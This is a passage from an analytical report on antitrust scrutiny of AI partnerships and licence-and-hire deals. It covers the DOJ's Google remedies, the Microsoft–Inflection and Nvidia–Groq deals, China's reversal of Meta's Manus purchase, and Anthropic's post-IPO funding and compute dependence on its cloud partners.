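Anthropic then opposed prior notice too, arguing in a brief with two industry groups that having to notify the DOJ would be a "significant disincentive" for Google and would probably stop such investments altogether (Godoy, 2025, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*). The judge had already refused Anthropic's request to take part in the remedies phase (Perlman, 2025, *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*). The DOJ therefore never got to question Anthropic's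 witness about these predictions.

### How good Anthropic's argument was

The claim about market value depends heavily on how quickly Google must sell. Buyers who know its deadline can offer less, and a low price might reduce what the next investors will pay Anthropic for new shares.

If a hypothetical developer worth $60 billion raised $6 billion by issuing new shares, the new investors would get about 9% of the company. If a hurried sale of the partner's stake cut the valuation by a fifth, they would get about 11%, and if it cut the valuation in half, nearly 17%. Existing shareholders would lose in both cases, but the developer would still raise its $6 billion unless investors were too worried to invest.

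A court could avoid much of this by allowing several years for the sale. One precedent is du Pont's stake in General Motors, which the Supreme Court ordered it to give up in 1961. Du Pont distributed the shares to its own shareholders over the next few years. Distribution would be awkward for a private company like Anthropic, which would end up with an enormous number of shareholders, but Google could have sold in stages. The drawback of a long deadline is that investors would know for years that more shares would be sold.

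There were probably enough buyers for Google's stake in Anthropic. Google had invested about $3 billion for roughly 10% of the company, according to GZERO Media's *The Justice Department ends its attempt to make Google sell its AI*. An economist testifying for Google told the court that capital for AI companies seemed "plentiful", and the judge agreed, noting that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Microsoft and Amazon could easily have afforded the stake, but a sale to either would have replaced one large technology company with another. Selling to investment funds would have been better for competition, though some of them might otherwise have bought new shares from Anthropic.

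Anthropic's argument about its rivals is stronger, because it does not depend on a quick sale. The order would have applied only to Google, so Microsoft could have gone on funding OpenAI while Anthropic lost one of its two main partners as a source of future investment. Anthropic would still have had Amazon's support but would have depended on it more, which is an odd result for a remedy meant to increase competition. Anthropic has raised far more money since then, but with Google still a shareholder, so its later success does not show what would have happened after a forced sale.

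Anthropic also had a lot to gain from the outcome. A higher valuation benefits its existing shareholders, and the company had committed to using Google's chips. Its opposition to prior notice makes its other predictions less convincing, because companies routinely wait 30 days before completing large acquisitions in the US. It is hard to believe that Google would give up a valuable investment to avoid the same wait.

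But the benefits of a sale looked small. By OpenAI's estimate, ChatGPT had about 85% of the American market for AI chatbots in December 2024, Gemini had 7% and Anthropic's Claude had 3%. If chatbots were going to threaten Google's search engine, the main threat was OpenAI, in which Google had no stake. Google's shares in Anthropic also carried no voting rights. The DOJ was probably right to withdraw the proposal, even though Anthropic overstated the harm.

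### What the court ordered

In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to make Google give notice of its AI investments. Google had broken the law through its distribution contracts, not through any acquisition or joint venture, so he thought the requirement was unrelated to the offence. He did not have to rule on a sale of the Anthropic stake because the DOJ no longer wanted one, but he would almost certainly have rejected it for the same reason. He rejected the sale of Chrome partly because Google had not used Chrome to impose its illegal restrictions.

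This reasoning would not protect a partnership in a merger case, because the investment itself is the alleged cause of the harm. An order to sell the investment, or to report the next one, is therefore closely tied to the alleged violation.

The judge did extend the ban on exclusive distribution to AI. Google cannot require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get access to its app store, or pay them to leave out a competing AI product. Agreements to pay for placing Gemini can last no more than a year. Google had already accepted most of these terms, and weeks before the hearing it had told three partners that they could install competing AI assistants. Google may still pay for placement as long as the deal isn't exclusive. The judgment lasts six years.

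Google's contracts therefore cannot prevent a developer such as Anthropic from offering its assistant to phone makers. These bans do not change the terms of Google's partnership with Anthropic.

Both sides have appealed. Google disputes the finding that it broke the law and the inclusion of AI products in the remedy. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) defends the finding and the inclusion of AI products, and asks the appeals court to reconsider only the judge's refusal to ban payments for default placement. The DOJ is not trying to revive the sale of AI investments or the notice requirement. The two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If the court overturns the finding that Google broke the law, the restrictions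 on Gemini will end along with the rest of the judgment.

American courts have also been reluctant to break up technology companies in other cases. In September 2026 another judge declined to make Google sell its advertising technology business. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the DOJ and FTC have tried three times to break up a large technology company and failed each time. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that the remedies in the two Google cases do not match the severity of the offences. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. Judge Mehta thought that the government had "overreached", and that judges who have to predict the future of a technology should be humble about it.

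### China's order against Meta and Manus

In the spring of 2026, China forced Meta to give up an AI acquisition on national security grounds, not competition grounds, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta had bought Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, for more than $2 billion in December 2025. Manus started in China but closed its offices there and moved to Singapore in 2025. Chinese officials began to investigate soon after Meta announced the purchase.

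China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued the order, not the State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles merger control. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the order as part of an effort to stop American companies from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property. Meta said the purchase complied fully with the law, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

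Separating the companies took months. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing links with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and would delete the data that some users had generated since the purchase, giving them until 23 August to make copies. The founders are back in charge, but it is unclear who will own the company, and the Chinese technology group Tencent may become its largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

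The case shows that a government can reverse a completed AI deal between companies based in other countries, at least if it has enough power over the people or businesses involved. It is weak evidence about what a competition authority could do, because Chinese officials did not have to define a market or show that customers would be worse off. Manus makes products that carry out tasks for users and does not train frontier models, so the order removed a product team from Meta without changing the number of frontier developers.

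A closer competition example is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, the British processor designer. The FTC sued to block the $40 billion deal in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm's designs to hold back rival chipmakers. The prospect of a long case, together with opposition from other authorities, was enough to make the companies abandon the deal two months later, without a court ruling. But Nvidia wanted to buy all of Arm, so there was no dispute about whether it would gain control.

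## How companies redesign deals around merger review

Nvidia and Arm abandoned their deal once they saw how hard approval would be to get. Companies that expect objections can instead restructure a deal so that an authority has less reason to object or no power to review it. In AI, some partners have accepted weaker rights over a developer, such as non-voting shares. Other large companies have licensed a start-up's technology and hired its team rather than buying it, which lawyers call a licence-and-hire deal.

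### Partnerships with weaker ties

To avoid merger control, a partner can take non-voting shares, decline a board seat and let the developer buy compute elsewhere. Purchases of non-voting shares are exempt from US merger reporting, and non-exclusive supply helped persuade the CMA that Google had no material influence over Anthropic.

If a partner gives up exclusivity for this reason, the authority gets roughly what it might have ordered as a remedy, without having to prove harm. But competition does not improve if the partner gives up only a formal right that it hardly used.

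It is hard to tell whether an inquiry caused such a change, because developers have their own reasons to want looser terms. The best evidence would be an internal document in which the partner's executives recommend the change because of the inquiry. Timing alone is weak evidence, but the case would be stronger if the partner got nothing in return, if similar partnerships that no authority was examining kept their old terms, or if the partner restored the old terms once the inquiry closed.

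By these tests, regulators probably influenced Microsoft's decision to give up its observer seat at OpenAI during the CMA's inquiry. Microsoft is not known to have received anything for the seat. It said it left because the new board had made good progress. That may be true, but an investor with $13 billion at stake would normally keep a free source of information unless it had become a liability.

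There is a weaker case that merger review led Microsoft to loosen its exclusivity with OpenAI in January 2025. The CMA linked the new terms to "OpenAI's demand for compute", and the companies had already needed extra compute agreements on top of their 2023 contract. Microsoft also received a large new commitment from OpenAI to buy its cloud services. The companies kept loosening their terms after the CMA closed its inquiry, which Microsoft would have had less reason to do if it had only wanted to satisfy the CMA.

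Still, Microsoft knew that the new compute terms would help its case. The CMA's footnotes on the terms cite both companies' replies from October 2024, so the companies were discussing them with officials three months before the announcement. On 13 January 2025, eight days before the announcement, Microsoft told the CMA that it was "no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier in practice". The inquiry may have affected the timing or helped OpenAI to bargain, but OpenAI would probably have won more freedom anyway.

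Public cases could understate how much merger control deters companies, because outsiders never see the partnerships that lawyers rewrote before the companies signed them. The same lack of evidence also makes deterrence easy to exaggerate.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

The details vary, but a typical deal has four steps:

1. The large company pays the start-up for a licence to its technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up still owns the technology and can license it to others.
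2. The start-up and its investors agree not to sue over the hiring of its staff, sometimes for a further payment.
3. The large company offers jobs to the founders and much of the technical team, who resign and sign new contracts.
4. The start-up passes much of the money to its shareholders and carries on under new managers, often in a different business.

In a takeover, the buyer pays shareholders directly, including employees who own shares. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer pays the company, whose board decides how much to pass on. Employees who move to the buyer also get a new salary and often new shares. Those who stay depend on what the board distributes, and their remaining shares are in a company that has lost its best-known people.

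Licensing a company's technology and hiring its staff is attractive partly because both can take effect at once, without the waiting period that a large takeover faces in the US. Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department probes Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq* cites a New York Times observation that AI companies increasingly use this structure, which often avoids the automatic review that a merger would trigger.

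### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. The company trained its own foundation models and ran a chatbot called Pi, which it promoted as emotionally intelligent. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft, which had already invested in Inflection and given it a line of credit, announced that it had hired several of its employees, including Suleyman and Simonyan. According to the CMA, Microsoft had hired almost the whole team.

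Microsoft's deal with Inflection was worth $650 million, according to MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* (2024). The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the contracts but omits the sums. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence and, separately, for a waiver of any legal claims over the hiring. It also increased Inflection's line of credit and agreed that some of the engineers it had hired would temporarily give Inflection technical support.

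UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, so it does not have to be a company. But in 2015 the Supreme Court distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", such as equipment or workers that a buyer could have found separately on the open market. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting engineers and licensing software separately, and whether any extra value came from Inflection having already used the people and technology together.

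The CMA thought Inflection's staff and their know-how would have been enough by themselves to count as an enterprise, and that Microsoft's licence from Inflection reinforced this. AI technology goes out of date quickly without further development, so the team that develops a model is the core of the business. The team Microsoft got had established projects and shared ways of working. It could start on Microsoft's products immediately, and it continued Inflection's work on consumer AI.

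Microsoft disagreed, arguing that each employee had chosen individually to resign, that no minimum number had to accept, and that hiring people from other companies is part of a free labour market. It said it had taken the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology, and could do what it liked with them.

The argument about individual choice is not very convincing, because Inflection and its investors had to sign the waiver before Microsoft made its offers. A company that recruits from a competitor does not normally pay it for permission. The support agreement also suggests that the know-how had moved to Microsoft, since Inflection's new staff needed help from people who now worked there.

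Microsoft's argument about ownership is better, since Inflection kept its product and could license its models to anyone. But the law requires only part of a business to change hands, so Inflection's survival did not prevent the CMA from finding a merger. The decision leaves some doubt about how many engineers a company can hire from one competitor before the CMA treats the hiring as a merger. Ordinary recruitment seems unlikely to count, because it rarely involves a whole team, a licence and a waiver.

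The deal also had to meet a size test. Inflection's UK turnover was too low, so the CMA used share of supply, measured by visits to chatbot websites in the UK in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had between 60% and 70% of the visits, with Inflection contributing at most 5 percentage points. The CMA counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft had acquired that influence too long ago for the CMA to review it in the OpenAI case, but the CMA could still use it to help establish jurisdiction over the Inflection deal.

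The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal at phase 1 in September 2024. Pi had very few users in the UK, and Inflection had not managed to increase or sustain that number. Competitors did not see Pi's emotional intelligence as much of a threat, and could easily copy any feature that became popular. Inflection had also begun to offer its models to businesses, but no potential customer that had evaluated them named an advantage over established alternatives.

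Other European authorities were more worried. The Dutch authority, ACM, described concerns that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant. The European Commission (2024) considered that Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots. Because Inflection had announced on the day of the deal that it would focus on a different business, the Commission regarded the agreements as a lasting change in the market, and therefore as a merger.

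But the deal fell below the EU's thresholds, so the Commission depended on referrals it had invited member states to make in July 2024. When those states withdrew their referrals after the Illumina judgment, the EU review lapsed before the Commission could decide whether the deal harmed competition.

Germany's Bundeskartellamt treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, although it had previously not considered itself able to review direct hiring under merger control, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft Inflection direct hiring as a new challenge for merger control* (2025). In the Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), its president describes such deals as a way of transferring a company's "competitive potential" to the buyer. The price of the Inflection deal was above the German threshold, but Inflection's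 chatbot, Pi, had too few German users for the authority to act.

So all three authorities considered the substance of the deal, not just its form. Microsoft avoided a full review in Brussels and Germany because Inflection was small there, not because Microsoft had licensed its technology and hired its staff instead of buying the company. The same contracts with a larger start-up would probably have led to a full review.

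### Nvidia and Groq

A deal's form matters more in the United States, at least in determining whether companies must report it. The most important test so far is Nvidia's deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for inference (running AI models after they are trained). Nvidia's chips dominate training but face more competition in inference.

The companies announced the deal on 24 December 2025. According to Groq, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's inference technology, and Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff joined Nvidia. Groq said it would remain independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and keep its cloud service running. Barchart's *As Lawmakers Zero In on Nvidia Groq Deal* reports that most of Groq's software engineers and hardware designers also moved to Nvidia.

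Sources disagree about the price. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal (2026) used $20 billion, a figure from early press reports, in a March 2026 letter to Nvidia. Nvidia's annual accounts, cited in The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), give a total of $17 billion, with $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year. Nvidia (2026) reported that it still owed nearly all of the second payment at the end of the quarter to April. The higher figure may include pay that staff receive only if they stay, which accountants treat as wages, not part of the price, but this is a guess.

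In its accounts, Nvidia also recorded $14.4 billion of the price as goodwill and only $2.5 billion as technology. Under American accounting rules, a company records goodwill only when it acquires a business, and goodwill includes the value of a trained team. Nvidia therefore told its investors that it had acquired a business, and that about 85% of the price was for something other than identifiable technology. Accounting definitions do not bind a competition court, but Nvidia's accounting makes it harder to describe the deal as just a licence.

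The DOJ is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department opened its inquiry shortly after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information.

One possible case against Nvidia is that it had a duty to report the Groq deal. A licence generally counts as a reportable purchase only if it is exclusive, and hiring people is not a purchase. But Warren and Blumenthal point to a federal rule that requires officials to disregard any device used "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty and to look at the substance of the deal. The DOJ would then have to prove that Nvidia structured the deal to avoid reporting it. Nvidia could reply that it had no use for Groq's cloud business, much as Microsoft told the CMA that it did not want a second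 chatbot.

Even if the DOJ won such a case, the penalty might not deter anyone. The maximum fine for failing to report was about $53,000 a day in 2025. A full year of that would cost Nvidia around $19 million, or about 0.1% of what it paid for the deal.

The DOJ could instead argue that the deal itself illegally reduced competition. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, expects this to be difficult because antitrust law generally depends on a change of control, and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. That is a little too pessimistic, since the Clayton Act also covers asset purchases that bring no control. The DOJ would still have to persuade a court that a team and a non-exclusive licence together count as an acquired asset, and that losing Groq as a competitor substantially lessened competition. Stanciuc thinks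 officials could seek fines but are unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal.

Nvidia defends the deal by saying it "did not acquire Groq, which continues to be a separate and independent business", according to Catenaa's *Nvidia 20bn deal with Groq to be probed by Senate*. Nvidia's spokesperson also called the deal a good example of how the American system rewards entrepreneurs. Stanciuc observes that these statements defend the result but do not explain why Nvidia chose the deal's structure.

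Warren and Blumenthal argue that Groq's independence means little in practice. Other companies can still license its technology, but the engineers who would have improved it now work for Nvidia, so the licence will become less valuable over time. The senators also cite a press report that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips until the Nvidia deal ended the talks. OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia. It may have had other reasons, but this episode is the best public evidence that the deal deprived a frontier developer of an alternative supplier.

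Nvidia had done something similar three months earlier, when it licensed technology from Enfabrica, a start-up whose products connect large numbers of AI chips.

### Similar deals and the companies left behind

Several other large technology companies have made deals of this kind. The prices below are the ones that news outlets reported at the time.

| Deal | What the buyer got | Reported price | What became of the start-up |
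|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | A licence, the chief executive and much of the team | About $330 million | Gave up its plan to train general-purpose models and focused on AI agents for businesses |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | A licence, both founders and some researchers | About $2.7 billion | Kept its chatbot app but stopped training its own large models |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | 49% of the company in non-voting shares, and the chief executive | About $14.3 billion | Still sells training data, but lost business from some large customers and cut staff |
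| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | A licence, the chief executive and some researchers | About $2.4 billion | Cognition, another company that makes AI coding tools, bought the rest within days |

The FTC has looked at the practice but does not appear to have brought a case against it. In 2024 the press reported that the agency was examining the Inflection and Adept deals. Its most concrete public step came in March 2026, when it and the DOJ requested comments on the reporting rules. Under a new rule, officials could at least learn of these deals in advance, although they would still need a legal case to stop one.

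Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all trained their own foundation models before their deals, and all three then gave up competing with the leading developers. Inflection turned to business customers. By August 2024 it had announced a limit on how much free users could talk to its chatbot, Pi, to save computing power, and was letting them export their conversations. It remained independent and still offered its models to others, but it no longer really competed with Microsoft's chatbot.

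But these companies may have been about to stop competing anyway. The CMA thought Inflection would have had significant difficulty winning customers even without the deal. If a start-up would otherwise have run out of money, a licence-and-hire deal does little harm to competition, and the start-up's investors get money back that they can put into new companies. The prospect of such a deal may also encourage people to found start-ups.

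New ventures more clearly gain money than staff from these deals. The engineers went to Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta or Nvidia, and pay that depends on staying gives them a reason not to leave soon. Windsurf is a partial exception, because its remaining staff and product went to a smaller competitor. There are too few cases to show how often staff go to smaller competitors, or how much of the investors' money goes back into companies that compete with the buyer.

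Groq seems more likely than Inflection to have become a serious competitor if it had kept its engineers. OpenAI was interested in its chips, and Nvidia would hardly have paid $17 billion for a team with poor prospects. Groq could still prove its critics wrong by releasing a new chip or licensing its technology to one of Nvidia's competitors.

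## Effects on who builds frontier models and how fast

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI each gave up competing at the frontier after a single deal. A merger decision would probably affect a developer the size of OpenAI or Anthropic more gradually, by changing how much its capital costs, when it gets its compute and which customers it reaches through a partner's cloud. A developer of that size can replace a partner's money much more easily than it could in 2023, but it would still struggle to replace the compute.

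### What Anthropic's partners now supply

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish the main terms of its partnerships beforehand. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), it blacked out many details, including chip prices and the revenue targets tied to some of Google's funding. The published totals are far larger than those in the FTC's study. The figures below are from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which took most of them from the final prospectus.

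| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested in Anthropic | About $18 billion | About $33 billion, including $10 billion alongside the share offering |
| Stake after the offering | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at the offering price | About $161 billion | About $147 billion |
| Minimum that Anthropic must spend on the partner's cloud | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | About $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |

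Google invested its latest $10 billion by exercising an option from a March 2026 agreement, which let it buy up to that amount of non-voting shares at the offering price (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*, 2026). Exercising the option reduced a separate $20 billion that Google had promised to provide on request. Anthropic had drawn none of that money by the end of June, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), so up to $10 billion should remain. Amazon has promised another $15 billion, in installments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

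*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion in its accounts at the end of September. The holding includes notes that could raise Amazon's stake to 23.6% if it converted them all. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports large gains on an unnamed "private company".

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), an amended prospectus, a company organised by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the directors. If an authority made Amazon or Google sell, an outside buyer would generally get voting shares, but the founders would keep their majority.

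Anthropic has promised to spend about six times what Amazon has invested in it, and nearly four times what Google has. In 2025, FTC staff worried about money going from partner to developer and back. But the partners' investments could now pay for only a small part of these contracts, so most of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

### Other sources of money

In 2019, few investors besides Microsoft would have risked $1 billion on OpenAI. By 2023 AI was popular with investors, but Microsoft's $10 billion was still more than venture funds normally put into one start-up. If an authority had blocked either investment, OpenAI would probably have had to train smaller models for a while.

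Other investors now provide much larger sums. SoftBank led OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025. OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026), and a group of investment firms including Sequoia and Coatue led a $65 billion round for Anthropic in May.

Anthropic then raised more from public markets than in any of its private rounds. Anthropic (2026) reported that its offering raised $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest. It also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to Google, Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. These suppliers therefore provided about 22% of the money Anthropic received from the two sales. The rocket and AI company SpaceX had raised $75 billion in its own offering in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

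If an authority had barred Amazon and Google from investing more in Anthropic after the offering, Anthropic would have lost up to $25 billion of promised funding. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and its share sales in November added $117.6 billion before costs. The lost funding would equal about a tenth of that total. Anthropic also needs less outside money than its compute contracts suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion in October.

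Investors may not always be this generous. AI shares were falling in early November, and some investors questioned the timing of Anthropic's offering, according to a Reuters report listed by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). A partner with a strategic interest might keep investing when others stop. But Google can defer some of its promised funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so its money may also be unavailable when Anthropic needs it most.

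Private credit is a less independent alternative than it looks. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone and the chip designer Broadcom set out to raise about $35 billion for chips. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, so Anthropic does not borrow the money itself (Tech Times, *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal*, 2026). Forkast puts the total for such chip leases at $71 billion and reports that the senior debt relies on Broadcom's credit rating, not Anthropic's. Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion in Anthropic notes, at 9% interest, in place of rent.

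Google guarantees lease payments at five American data centres that will run its chips for Anthropic, according to 智通财经's *谷歌母公司为Anthropic提供350亿美元融资支持 加码美国AI数据中心建设* (2026). Google must pay if Fluidstack, the cloud company that operates the leases, fails to. Builders issued more than $15 billion of bonds backed by these guarantees in the nine months to June.

An authority could ask Google to stop giving such guarantees because they tie Anthropic's expansion to a competitor. If lenders then charged three percentage points more on a hypothetical $15 billion of debt, Anthropic would pay an extra $450 million a year. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate the increase would add little more than 1% to its annual bill. The greater danger is that lenders would refuse to finance some of the sites without a guarantor, and the compute would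 arrive late or not at all.

### Compute

Delayed compute is harder to replace than lost investment. Demand for Claude in 2026 surprised Anthropic, which signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Some of the compute it bought in a hurry was expensive. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term compute and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). So a developer whose partner failed to supply compute could find some replacement capacity within months, if it could afford it.

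Anthropic can now choose between several suppliers. Its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion it has promised to spend on compute and infrastructure. The largest newcomer is SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, which should receive about $3.1 billion a month once it delivers all the promised capacity. That is almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in an average month of the third quarter.

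This capacity is also less secure. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027, and SpaceXAI trains competing models. A developer that replaced its investor with such a supplier would still depend on a rival, but one with no stake in the developer's success.

Anthropic also depends on Google more than a count of its suppliers would suggest. Google designs the chips, known as TPUs, that Anthropic uses at the five guaranteed sites and in some of its chip leases. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, an amount not included in its $895.4 billion total. It also uses chips from Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, but moving work from one kind of chip to another takes time and new software. Anthropic would therefore find it much harder to replace Google as a chip designer than as a shareholder.

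An authority would be unlikely to order a partner to stop supplying chips, since most remedies try to keep supply open. The more realistic worry is that a partner forced to sell its shares in a developer loses interest in it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested". Owning shares in Anthropic gives a cloud company a reason not to do so. A partner without shares would still have a contract worth more than $100 billion to protect. That should keep it from refusing supply outright, but perhaps not from delaying it by a few months when chips are short.

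Other capacity may not be ready either. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits, though it says that having several suppliers gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller developer.

Loosening a partnership can also increase a developer's compute. Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier in 2023. By November 2026 OpenAI had signed contracts worth $730.4 billion, including $250 billion with Microsoft and about $300 billion with Oracle, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). These are maximum values, which OpenAI may never fully spend. Still, no single company was likely to build so much so quickly. If the CMA had been able to end Microsoft's exclusivity in 2023, OpenAI might have begun these deals a year or more earlier. But some of the chips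 it gained would otherwise have gone to other developers, because chipmakers were already selling all they could make.

### Customers

Many businesses buy Claude through an account they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 48% in the first half of 2026 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Given Anthropic's revenue in those periods, the last two figures imply a share of about 40% in the third quarter, so direct sales were growing faster by then.

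PitchBook (2026) points out that Anthropic's revenue and funding would both suffer if Amazon or Google reduced its commitment to the company. That is true if a partner chooses to withdraw, but a merger remedy need not have this effect. The large cloud companies already sell models from many developers in which they own no stake. Amazon would also lose fees and cloud customers if it stopped selling Claude, whether or not it owned shares in Anthropic.

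Losing cloud distribution would hurt a younger developer more than Anthropic. Large businesses already know Claude and could buy it directly, but they might never try an unfamiliar model that their cloud provider did not offer.

### What research on acquisitions predicts

No authority has blocked an AI partnership, so nobody has been able to measure what happens to a developer after a block. The FTC's staff study did not estimate how partnerships affect the pace of development. The closest evidence comes from research on takeovers.

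In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed more than 16,000 drug projects. Development of an acquired drug was about 23% less likely to continue if the buyer already had a drug for the same kind of illness with the same mechanism than if it did not. The effect was stronger when the buyer faced little competition or its patent had many years left. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", made to end a competing project. These deals were unusually common just below the size at which American law required companies to report them.

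The main result applies poorly to minority stakes in frontier developers. A drug company that buys a project can stop it, whereas Google cannot order Anthropic to stop training Claude and would lose a lot of money if it did. The result is more relevant to licence-and-hire deals, since several of the start-ups involved stopped training large models. The finding about reporting thresholds probably applies best, because partners also choose forms of investment they don't have to report.

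Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, in *Kill Zone* (2020), studied nine large purchases of software companies by Google and Facebook between 2006 and 2018. In the three years after each purchase, venture investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40% relative to the rest of the software industry. They suggest that early users see little point in switching to a start-up's product if they expect the dominant platform to buy the start-up and add the product's features. The start-up then attracts fewer users and sells for less, which makes it look like a worse investment.

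Frontier AI does not look like a kill zone, a market where investors avoid funding competitors to dominant firms. Investors have put record amounts into OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which compete directly with Google. But nine purchases are a small sample, and these two developers are exceptional. The partnerships may have reassured other investors, or they may have drawn money away from developers that had no partner. A count of the promising teams that failed to raise money because Microsoft, Amazon and Google had already chosen their partners would be more informative.

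Investors fund start-ups partly because they hope to sell them, and other studies find that takeovers encourage investment. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer (2022) examined a much larger set of purchases by big technology companies and found that venture funding in the same areas rose briefly afterwards. Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov (2017), in *Venture Capital Investments and Merger and Acquisition Activity Around the World*, found more venture investment after countries made takeovers easier, and less after American states passed laws against hostile takeovers.

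This argument no longer applies well to OpenAI or Anthropic. Few companies could afford to buy either one, and Anthropic's investors can now sell their shares on the stock market. It applies better to a new developer whose backers might hope that Amazon will buy it or invest heavily in it. A strict policy on partnerships could therefore discourage new developers more than it restrains existing ones, contrary to a competition authority's aims.

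Christian Fons-Rosen, Pau Roldan-Blanco and Tom Schmitz tried to combine these effects in *The Effects of Startup Acquisitions on Innovation and Economic Growth*, using a model of the American economy fitted to data on acquisitions and patents. In the model, acquisitions encourage people to found start-ups but make large companies innovate less themselves, and buyers leave more of the start-ups' ideas unused. Banning all start-up acquisitions in the model would raise economic growth by 0.03 percentage points a year. Such a small net effect from such a drastic policy gives little support to confident claims in either direction, especially about minority stakes, which differ from takeovers.

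### How far compute still sets the pace

A partner's power over the speed of development depends on how much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Outsiders had usually estimated more.

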